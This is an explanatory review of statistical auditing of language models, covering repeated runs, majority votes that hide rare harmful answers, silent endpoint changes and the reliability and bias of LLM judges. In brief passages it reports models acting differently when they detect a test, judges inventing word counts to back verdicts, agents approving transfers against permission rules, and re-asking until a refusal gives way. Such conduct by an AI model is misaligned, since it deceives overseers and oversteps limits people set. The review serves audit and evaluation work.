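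Detecting a difference between two conditions, such as gifts for men and gifts for women, takes many more runs. In Żatuchin's simulations of one model and one prompt, five runs per condition detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time with a standard rank test. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs, and detecting a medium difference that often took 30 or more.

The paper's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, ranging from 5–7 for exploratory work to 15–20 for rigorous work. The second version withdraws these recommendations because the figures supporting them came from artificial data that the analysis software had substituted for the real answers.

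### How the pilot rule did on outside data

Żatuchin then registered an analysis plan and tested the reliability formula on three collections of repeated answers from other teams. Two concern political bias. Motoki and colleagues had given ChatGPT the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a questionnaire on political views, 100 times under each of five personas. Rozado had given 24 models 11 political tests, ten times each, and eight of those tests had a numerical scale that Żatuchin could use. The third collection contained ten runs of five models on benchmark tasks at temperature zero.

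For each persona or model, Żatuchin estimated the variances from the first ten runs and used them to predict the reliability of averages over a given number of runs. Żatuchin then compared each prediction with the correlation between the averages of two separate, randomly chosen sets of runs. A prediction within 0.05 of that correlation counted as a success. Of 39 predictions, 37 succeeded, two succeeded partly and none failed.

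The ten predictions for ChatGPT are the strongest evidence. They extrapolated from ten rounds to averages of 20 and 50 rounds, and the largest error was 0.038. The other 29 predictions were easier because those collections have only ten runs, so the same runs supplied both the estimate and the check. On the benchmark tasks, reliability at five runs was also above 0.99 for every model, so a large error was unlikely.

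The outside data did not support a fixed number of runs. Żatuchin had predicted that five runs would never reach a reliability of 0.80, but that prediction failed in all three collections. On the political tests, 22 of the 24 models reached 0.80. One of the other two, qwen-14b-chat, had a reliability of about 0.07, so an audit that averaged five of its runs would have measured almost entirely noise.

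For research on political bias, ten rounds can therefore show how many more are needed to measure a model's answers to a questionnaire precisely. They can't show whether the questionnaire captures the bias that users meet in ordinary conversations. The test also doesn't establish how well the method works for brands, its own field, because no other group has published repeated answers about them. Żatuchin collected all the brand data himself and runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells a product based on the method.

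### Why the vote is the wrong thing to report

Suppose a model gives harmful medical advice in 10% of runs and sound advice in the rest. A majority vote over five runs returns the harmful advice less than 1% of the time, and a vote over 21 runs returns it about once in 740,000. An auditor who looked only at the winning answer would call the model safe, yet one in ten users who ask once would get the harmful advice.

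An auditor who keeps every answer has a good chance of seeing the problem. As with right answers and a verifier, the chance that an answer with probability p appears at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 10% answer | Chance of seeing a 1% answer | Highest rate still plausible if it never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 14% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 6% |
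| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 1% |

The last column gives the upper 95% confidence limit. Twenty clean runs are compatible with harmful advice in one answer out of seven. If a service receives a question a million times, even a 0.1% rate means a thousand harmful answers. At that rate, an auditor would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The same arithmetic applies to attacks. *The Instability of Safety* warns that people can exploit borderline prompts by asking until the model complies. If a model refuses such a prompt 90% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it to comply at least once. For this threat, the chance of at least one harmful answer in many attempts matters more than the rate per answer.

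Measuring stability alone isn't enough either, because a flip rate of 10% could mean that one answer in ten recommends a different but equally good treatment or a dangerous dose. A useful report gives the exact prompt, the number of runs, and the count for each type of answer, including the rare ones.

Searching for rare answers also changes the best way to divide a fixed number of calls among prompts. Suppose 5% of the prompts in a field produce a harmful answer in 10% of runs, and the rest never do. With 400 calls, asking 20 prompts 20 times each has a 59% chance of finding at least one harmful answer, while asking 400 prompts once each has an 87% chance. Once a prompt has produced a harmful answer, repeating it shows how often it does so.

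### Cached replies and silent changes

All these formulas assume that every run is a fresh draw from the same distribution. If a service caches its reply to a prompt and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives, 50 runs contain only one draw, and a model that would split 70 to 30 between two answers looks perfectly stable. Nowak names caching as one reason repeated calls may not be independent. Identical long replies at a temperature above zero are a warning sign. Changing the prompt slightly avoids such a cache, but the audit then mixes the effect of wording with the randomness between runs.

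The distribution of answers can also change during the audit. If a model always answers A until the provider updates it and always answers B afterwards, 50 runs before the update and 50 after it look like an even split. An auditor can tell that the model was stable before and after the update only by checking when each run took place.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that such changes are common. The researchers checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which ten providers offer their models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. The method compares the probabilities of single tokens, so it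 can detect changes too small to affect any final answer.

It costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives, but it needs token probabilities, which only some endpoints reveal. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without them. The method searches for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output distribution, then keeps sampling those inputs, and has run on 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead sends one fixed set of prompts to every endpoint and adds up the evidence as replies arrive. An auditor could run a check of this kind alongside the main questions.

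A simpler precaution is to compare early and late runs within the audit. Żatuchin did this for Motoki and colleagues' 100 rounds. Using a standard test, he found a shift in 16% of the combinations of political question and persona, and in none of the combinations with politically neutral questions. Another of his tests flagged 142 of the 180 neutral combinations, so he recommends replacing that test.

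Models can also treat a situation as a test. As cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's audit found signs in 43% of transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 was doing this and that it affected the model's choices. Repeating such a test cannot show how the model behaves when it does not treat the situation as a test.

### When the provider gains from more votes

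Sometimes the provider runs the vote and the user pays for it. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) examines what happens when the price depends on the number of reasoning paths. The provider then earns more by sampling more paths, and the user can't see how many the answer needed.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a public stopping rule isn't a sufficient safeguard against a dishonest provider, even if the provider must also disclose every answer in order. One such rule is adaptive self-consistency, which ends the vote once one answer is clearly ahead. The user can check that the reported sequence ended as soon as the rule allowed, but can't check anything beyond that sequence. The provider can therefore generate extra answers and present them so that each one seems necessary.

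The paper then considers an auditor who knows the model's answer probabilities and exactly how the provider might cheat. The auditor calculates how much more probable the reported sequence of answers would be under cheating than under honest sampling, and raises an alarm if the ratio is too high. For a single sequence, no test with the same false-alarm rate catches more cheating than one based on this ratio. But the provider can calculate the ratio too, and stop adding answers just before the alarm would go off.

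Qiu and colleagues simulated this using stored answers from several open models, with an alarm set to falsely flag an honest provider at most 10% of the time. For the three models they report in detail, the typical AIME problem allowed only three to five extra paths, but the averages ranged from 70 to 101 because a few problems allowed hundreds or thousands. On the easier GSM8K problems, the typical problem allowed none. The opportunity is greatest when the two leading answers are almost tied, because an honest vote would also need many samples, so a long one looks normal.

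The simulation shows that overcharging is possible, but the paper offers no evidence that any provider does it. The extra answers are genuine samples from the model, so the user loses money but doesn't receive an invented result. Qiu and colleagues conclude that even the most powerful audit cannot reliably detect the deception. This holds for an audit of one sequence, but they acknowledge that evidence pooled over many queries would limit how often and how much a provider could overcharge. For open-weight models, secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could also confirm that the provider ran the vote as promised. Both are much harder to apply to a proprietary model, because its provider will not disclose the weights or the details of how the model runs.

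## Using a model's repeated verdicts to audit other systems

An audit can produce thousands of outputs, more than human reviewers can read, so many auditors use an LLM judge, a language model that checks the outputs of another system. The judge receives one output and a rule, such as "the review must not exceed 200 words", and returns a verdict, usually with a short justification. Judges can also score an output or pick the better of two.

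A model used to judge other systems can, like any model, give different answers about the same case from one run to the next. Running it several times picks out the borderline cases that a person should check, though a verdict that never changes may still be wrong.

### Percentage agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two runs give the same verdict. It can be high simply because the judge gives one verdict much more often than the other. If a judge passes 99% of outputs at random, two runs will agree on about 98% of them.

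Chance-corrected measures try to allow for this. Many have the form

(Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ),

where Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The measures differ in how they define chance. Cohen's kappa assumes that each run keeps its own overall pass rate but hands out its verdicts at random. Gwet's AC1 uses a baseline that shrinks when nearly all verdicts are the same. With two possible verdicts and an overall pass rate q, it is 2q(1 − q).

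Suppose a judge checks 100 outputs twice, and the two runs differ on two outputs, one in each direction:

| Both runs pass | Both runs fail | Runs differ | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 49 | 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 97 | 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 98 | 0 | 2 | 98% | −0.01 | 0.98 |

Percentage agreement is the same in every row, but kappa falls to near zero when almost every output passes, because chance would produce about 98% agreement. If both runs fail the same single output, kappa rises from −0.01 to 0.49. In real data from *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items but had a kappa of 0.00.

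Statisticians disagree about how to measure agreement when nearly all the items are alike. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes two positions. Gwet objects that kappa's baseline treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show for such items with any measure. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) adds a warning from Vach and Gerke that AC1 measures something different from kappa, so replacing kappa with it does not correct the original result.

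The low kappa in the last row is a useful warning for an audit. Each run failed one output, but not the same one, so the data give no evidence that the judge can find the same violation twice. Percentage agreement instead shows how often a second run would change the verdict. If auditors publish the counts, readers can calculate either measure.

The same correction applies to comparisons between a judge and human labels. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between those figures, because 84.9% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.70 if the experts preferred each side about equally often. The rest may come from ties, which the 84.9%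 excludes and the kappa seems to include.

### Steady verdicts on shifting grounds

A model acting as a judge can give the same verdict repeatedly for different reasons. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) measured verdict stability and reasoning stability separately for two human-resources applications. One writes an employee's performance review from a manager's notes, and the other writes a "career vision statement" for a worker. Four models wrote texts for 80 invented employees, which gave 320 outputs. The same four models then judged every output at temperature zero, in batches of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 runs.

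The rules were either objective, such as a word limit or a required phrase, or subjective, such as a rule about tone. Average verdict agreement was between 99.30% and 99.99% for both applications and both kinds of rule. For the smallest judge, with 8 billion parameters, agreement fell to 88.6% on a rule that combined several conditions. On one rule about headlines, the judges' verdicts agreed 99.80% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two runs, was again much lower, at 0.523.

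To compare the grounds, Shergadwala processed the justifications in three steps:

1. Software extracted the core of each justification. For a counting rule this was the number, for a rule about required text it was the quoted passage, and for a rule about tone it was the assertion without its filler words.
2. A small model turned each extract into a vector, and a clustering program grouped vectors that pointed in almost the same direction. The threshold was strict enough to keep "155" apart from "156".
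3. The share of runs in the largest group became the reasoning stability.

The results, pooled over all 90 runs, ranged widely:

| Rule | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Performance review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| Career statement keeps to its word limit | 30% |
| Career statement sounds action-oriented | 35% |
| Performance review avoids corporate jargon | 76% |
| Performance review gives at least two project examples | 96% |
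| Performance review contains a required phrase | 99% |

The word counts are the clearest failure. A text has only one length, so only one group can have the correct count, and the largest group held 19% of the runs on average. If the software extracted the numbers correctly, at least four-fifths of the judges' counts for the performance reviews were wrong.

Shergadwala suggests that the verdicts stayed the same because the judges invented numbers to support a verdict they had already reached. The counts could also have varied without crossing the 200-word limit. A judge that counts 185 words in one run and 192 in the next will pass the text both times. The prompt's output format also listed the justification before the verdict, which makes invention after the fact less likely. If the counts simply stayed on one side of the limit, the verdicts would start to flip for texts close to it.

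The low scores for tone are less worrying, because the model may cite "transform" as an action-oriented word in one run and "lead" in another, and both can be right. The strict threshold chosen to separate neighbouring numbers may also have counted paraphrases of the same reason as different reasons. Reasoning stability also depends on the number of runs. With five, it can't fall below 20% even if every justification is different, which is partly why the word-count rule scored 33% in batches of five and 19% over all 90.

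Shergadwala recommends using a program to check every rule it can, such as word limits, valid file formats and required phrases, and leaving tone and reading comprehension to the judge. The case for this is strong because a few lines of code count words correctly every time and are almost free to run. A judge's invented count does harm even when the verdict is right, because a human reviewer who reads "185 words" in the audit file will assume it is a real count.

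The study measured repeatability and did not check whether the verdicts were right, as Shergadwala acknowledges. A judge that passed every text regardless of its content would have had 100% verdict agreement. Pass rates on some rules were very high, so the judges had few violations to find. Adding texts that deliberately broke each rule would have shown whether the judges could detect violations.

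### Choosing between two good answers

Judges look much less steady in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026). Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two good answers to each of 29 tasks, from coding to ethics, repeating each choice 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most frequent one.

Flip rates varied widely around the average. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 tasks, but its flip rate was above 20% on another 8. The median flip rate was only 4%. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one reasoning task, where its most frequent verdict got only 44% of the runs. A flip rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also declare a tie, which gave them three possible verdicts.

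Yagubyan concludes that about one in seven evaluations would change on a second run. That understates the instability, because two single runs can differ more often than the flip rate, here up to about 24% of the time.

GPT-4o-mini also appeared to favour one position. The answer labelled A won on 21 of the 29 tasks (72%), too many to attribute to chance, although the judges' separate scores for the two answers were nearly identical. The reason is unclear because the paper describes A both as the answer shown first, with the order shuffled between trials, and as the answer written by GPT-4o-mini. If the second description is right, the judge may have preferred its own model's writing, a possibility that Yagubyan acknowledges.

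How many runs would settle a verdict? Yagubyan drew smaller sets of verdicts at random from the 50 and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50:

| Verdicts per vote | Match with the 50-trial majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 3 | about 90% |
| 11 | about 95% |
| 20 | about 97% |

On the 15 least stable tasks, it took 15 verdicts to reach even 90%.

This calculation measures departures from the judge's own 50-trial majority, not from a human's choice or any other standard of quality. If a judge favours the first answer, so does its 50-trial majority, and a vote of 11 reproduces that bias. Yagubyan calls the departures "incorrect outcomes" and estimates 13.6 of them in a 100-question benchmark, but some may have been better verdicts than the majority's.

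### Why the two studies differ so much

The two studies set their judges very different tasks:

| | Human-resources rules | Paired answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Does this text follow the rule? | Which answer is better? |
| Difficulty | Not selected for close cases | Deliberately close |
| Temperature | 0 | 1.0 |
| Presentation | Same every time | Order shuffled between runs |

Temperature explains part of the difference. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at temperature zero, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Those tests used only ten trials per task, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

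The similar quality of the paired answers probably explains much of the rest. Their average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the judges had little reason to prefer either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides direct evidence for this. It describes a judge that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes, the judge's verdict changed only where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

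A stronger judge at temperature zero still gives inconsistent verdicts on some comparisons. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each. Gemini gave the same verdict every time on 80% of the prompts, and the mean flip rate was 6.4%. The same model won overall in all ten runs.

So neither 99% nor 13.6% describes LLM judges in general. An auditor has to measure stability on the rules and outputs being audited, and should ideally report borderline cases separately, because an average over many easy cases will make almost any judge look stable.

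### Judges with a steady bias

Running a judge repeatedly can't reveal a bias that is present in every run. Norman and colleagues tested for position bias by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time, so they measured bias as the distance from 50%. Two judges with test–retest reliability above 0.95 had large biases, 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias was only 0.2 points, so the problem varies by judge. Swapping the order of the answers detects it with little extra work.

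Other biases have no such simple test, because they come from the standard that a judge applies. In *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, scores from three different judges varied two to four times as much as scores from ten runs of GPT-4o Mini. When the judges checked whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o Mini required an explicit statement in the text, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference. Ten runs of either judge would look stable but would not reveal the other's standard.

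LLM judges can also share a standard that people don't. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges rate analyses of European human rights cases. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement about how comprehensive the analyses were was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among three human annotators. Each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the average human rating (0.16 to 0.33). The paper therefore warns against replacing people with LLM judges. But the human average is an unreliable reference, because the annotators agreed so little that even a perfect judge could hardly have correlated with it above about 0.5.

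The most thorough evidence comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark 977 Brazilian school essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000, plus 1,400 essays in English. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, although the only evidence for the date is Sunkavalli's own records.

The judges ranked the Brazilian essays about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, but they differed in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below it. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because subtracting 189 points from every essay's mark leaves the ranking unchanged.

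More runs don't correct severity either. Repeated marks for the same essay by the same judge typically varied by about 43 points. Averaging three marks reduces that to 25 points, and averaging 100 to about 4, but neither corrects a judge that is 189 points too harsh. By the study's standard, marks were repeatable after one run for nine judges and after two for the other three. But accuracy was worse. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's marks were further from a trained human marker's than a second human marker's were.

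Severity matters most when a score decides something. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed essays that the human reference passed so often that they made up 56% of all the essays. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-marked essays to estimate the judge's average offset and corrected for it. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but 16% of the essays now passed when they should have failed, so the judge still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong. (The Brazilian reference marks came from online practice platforms, with one set of marks per essay, so some of these "errors" may be the humans'.)

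### When the judge's version changes

An auditor who repeats an audit next year will probably use a newer judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in all five the average mark moved by more than chance could explain:

| Change of judge | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
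| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' marks fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. The shifts had no consistent direction, even within one company's models. During the study, the provider cut off Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4, which made it impossible to repeat the earlier marking with the same judge.

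Sunkavalli also reports two predictions that failed. The first was that a new version of a judge would differ in severity but agree with humans about as much as the old one. Agreement also changed in four of the five pairs. The second was that correcting for severity would change which judge agreed best with humans, but Sunkavalli found no reliable sign of that.

Changing a judge's version seems to have less effect when the judge only compares answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of human-labelled judgements. They made nine comparisons between consecutive MiniMax releases across different sets and found no significant change in accuracy. Among the Qwen3 models, accuracy improved reliably only from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on two of the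 sets.

The two results are compatible because a judge that scores everything 100 points lower still picks the same winner from a pair, even though its absolute scores are no longer reliable.

Yang and colleagues found that accurate judges keep some of their biases. The newest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. On a test designed to mislead judges, voting over five verdicts instead of using one raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Its errors were so strongly correlated across repeated verdicts that five votes carried little more information than one.

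### Replayable decisions and justified ones

Banks care especially about repeatability because a regulator may ask months later how they reached a decision. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models 16 times on financial tasks at temperature zero. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, produced identical text every time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time. They concluded that small models suit regulated work and the large one does not comply.

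That conclusion goes too far, because a test of five models can't show that size causes the difference, and requiring identical wording is stricter than requiring the same decision. More importantly, a small model would pass the test even if it misread a balance sheet the same way 16 times.

Khatchadourian's later work separates whether a decision is replayable from whether it is justified. A decision is replayable if the same case under the same conditions leads to it again. It is justified if the evidence available at the time and the applicable rule support it. Suppose a bank requires a manager's approval for transfers above $10,000, and an AI agent approves a $12,000 transfer without it in every run. That decision is replayable but not justified. Conversely, an agent might check a customer's identity and balance in a different order each time and still reach a justified decision.

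A repeated decision can also rest on different evidence in each run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined agents that investigate faulty financial data by calling tools, such as a database search. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of 50 invented cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested newer models and also compared the agents' tool inputs and the results they got back. On average, about 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's gave the most common decision for the case, but only 51.5% and 45.0% followed the most common path. In one case, Sonnet 5 passed the problem to a human in all three runs. In the first run, its search for earlier fixes found nothing. In the other two, it used a different search term and found a record of 50 similar cases. The decision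 may have been right every time, but only two of the three runs had that record to support it.

Many differences in the path are harmless, and Khatchadourian treats them as a reason to inspect a case, not as errors. In the same study's banking tests, agents sometimes repeated permission decisions that conflicted with the rules written for the test.

Incomplete records can make agreement look better than it is. Khatchadourian took the logs of 48 runs and deleted the first tool call from each, then deleted all the calls. The logs still agreed perfectly because they were all missing the same calls. Comparing them with a second log, written as each tool finished, revealed the deletions in all 48 runs.

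### What an audit record should hold

These failures determine what an auditor needs to keep. Each item in the record guards against a particular mistake:

| Item | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Every verdict, with the judge's full response | Losing rare verdicts in a vote, or counting an unreadable response as a verdict |
| Exact model version and date of each run | Mistaking a new judge for a change in the audited system |
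| Full prompt, settings and order of the options | Mistaking a bias in the question for a finding |
| Number of runs and the rule for combining them | Reading three identical verdicts as if they were 50 |
| The output checked and the evidence the judge received | Accepting a repeated verdict that nothing supports |
| A sample with human labels | Trusting a judge that is consistently wrong |

The full responses matter because software often fills in missing verdicts without recording that it did so. Yang and colleagues tested debates between judges with a program that recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict. The program didn't save the responses, so they couldn't tell how much of the apparent benefit came from debate. Some of Khatchadourian's older records have the same flaw, because the program entered a default decision wherever it found none.

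The exact version of a judge model can also be uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested its main judge under a name that always points to the latest version, and didn't log which version answered in the main runs. A separate stability test on the same day did log the version, so the main runs probably used the same one.

The human-labelled sample is expensive, but it is the only part of the audit that can show whether the verdicts are right. It has to contain enough violations to test the judge. If 2% of outputs break a rule, a random sample of 100 will contain about two violations, and a judge that passes everything will agree with the human labels about 98% of the time. An auditor can add outputs that people have already flagged, or write some that deliberately break the rule. Even if the judge catches all of 50 violations, it could be missing up to about 6% of violations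 of that kind. At least two people should label the sample separately, because a judge can't be held to a standard that people disagree on.

An auditor can use the same sample to detect a change in the judge. Sunkavalli calculated that re-marking 20 fixed essays with the old and new versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. The comparison only works if the auditor stores the old version's marks before the provider withdraws that version.
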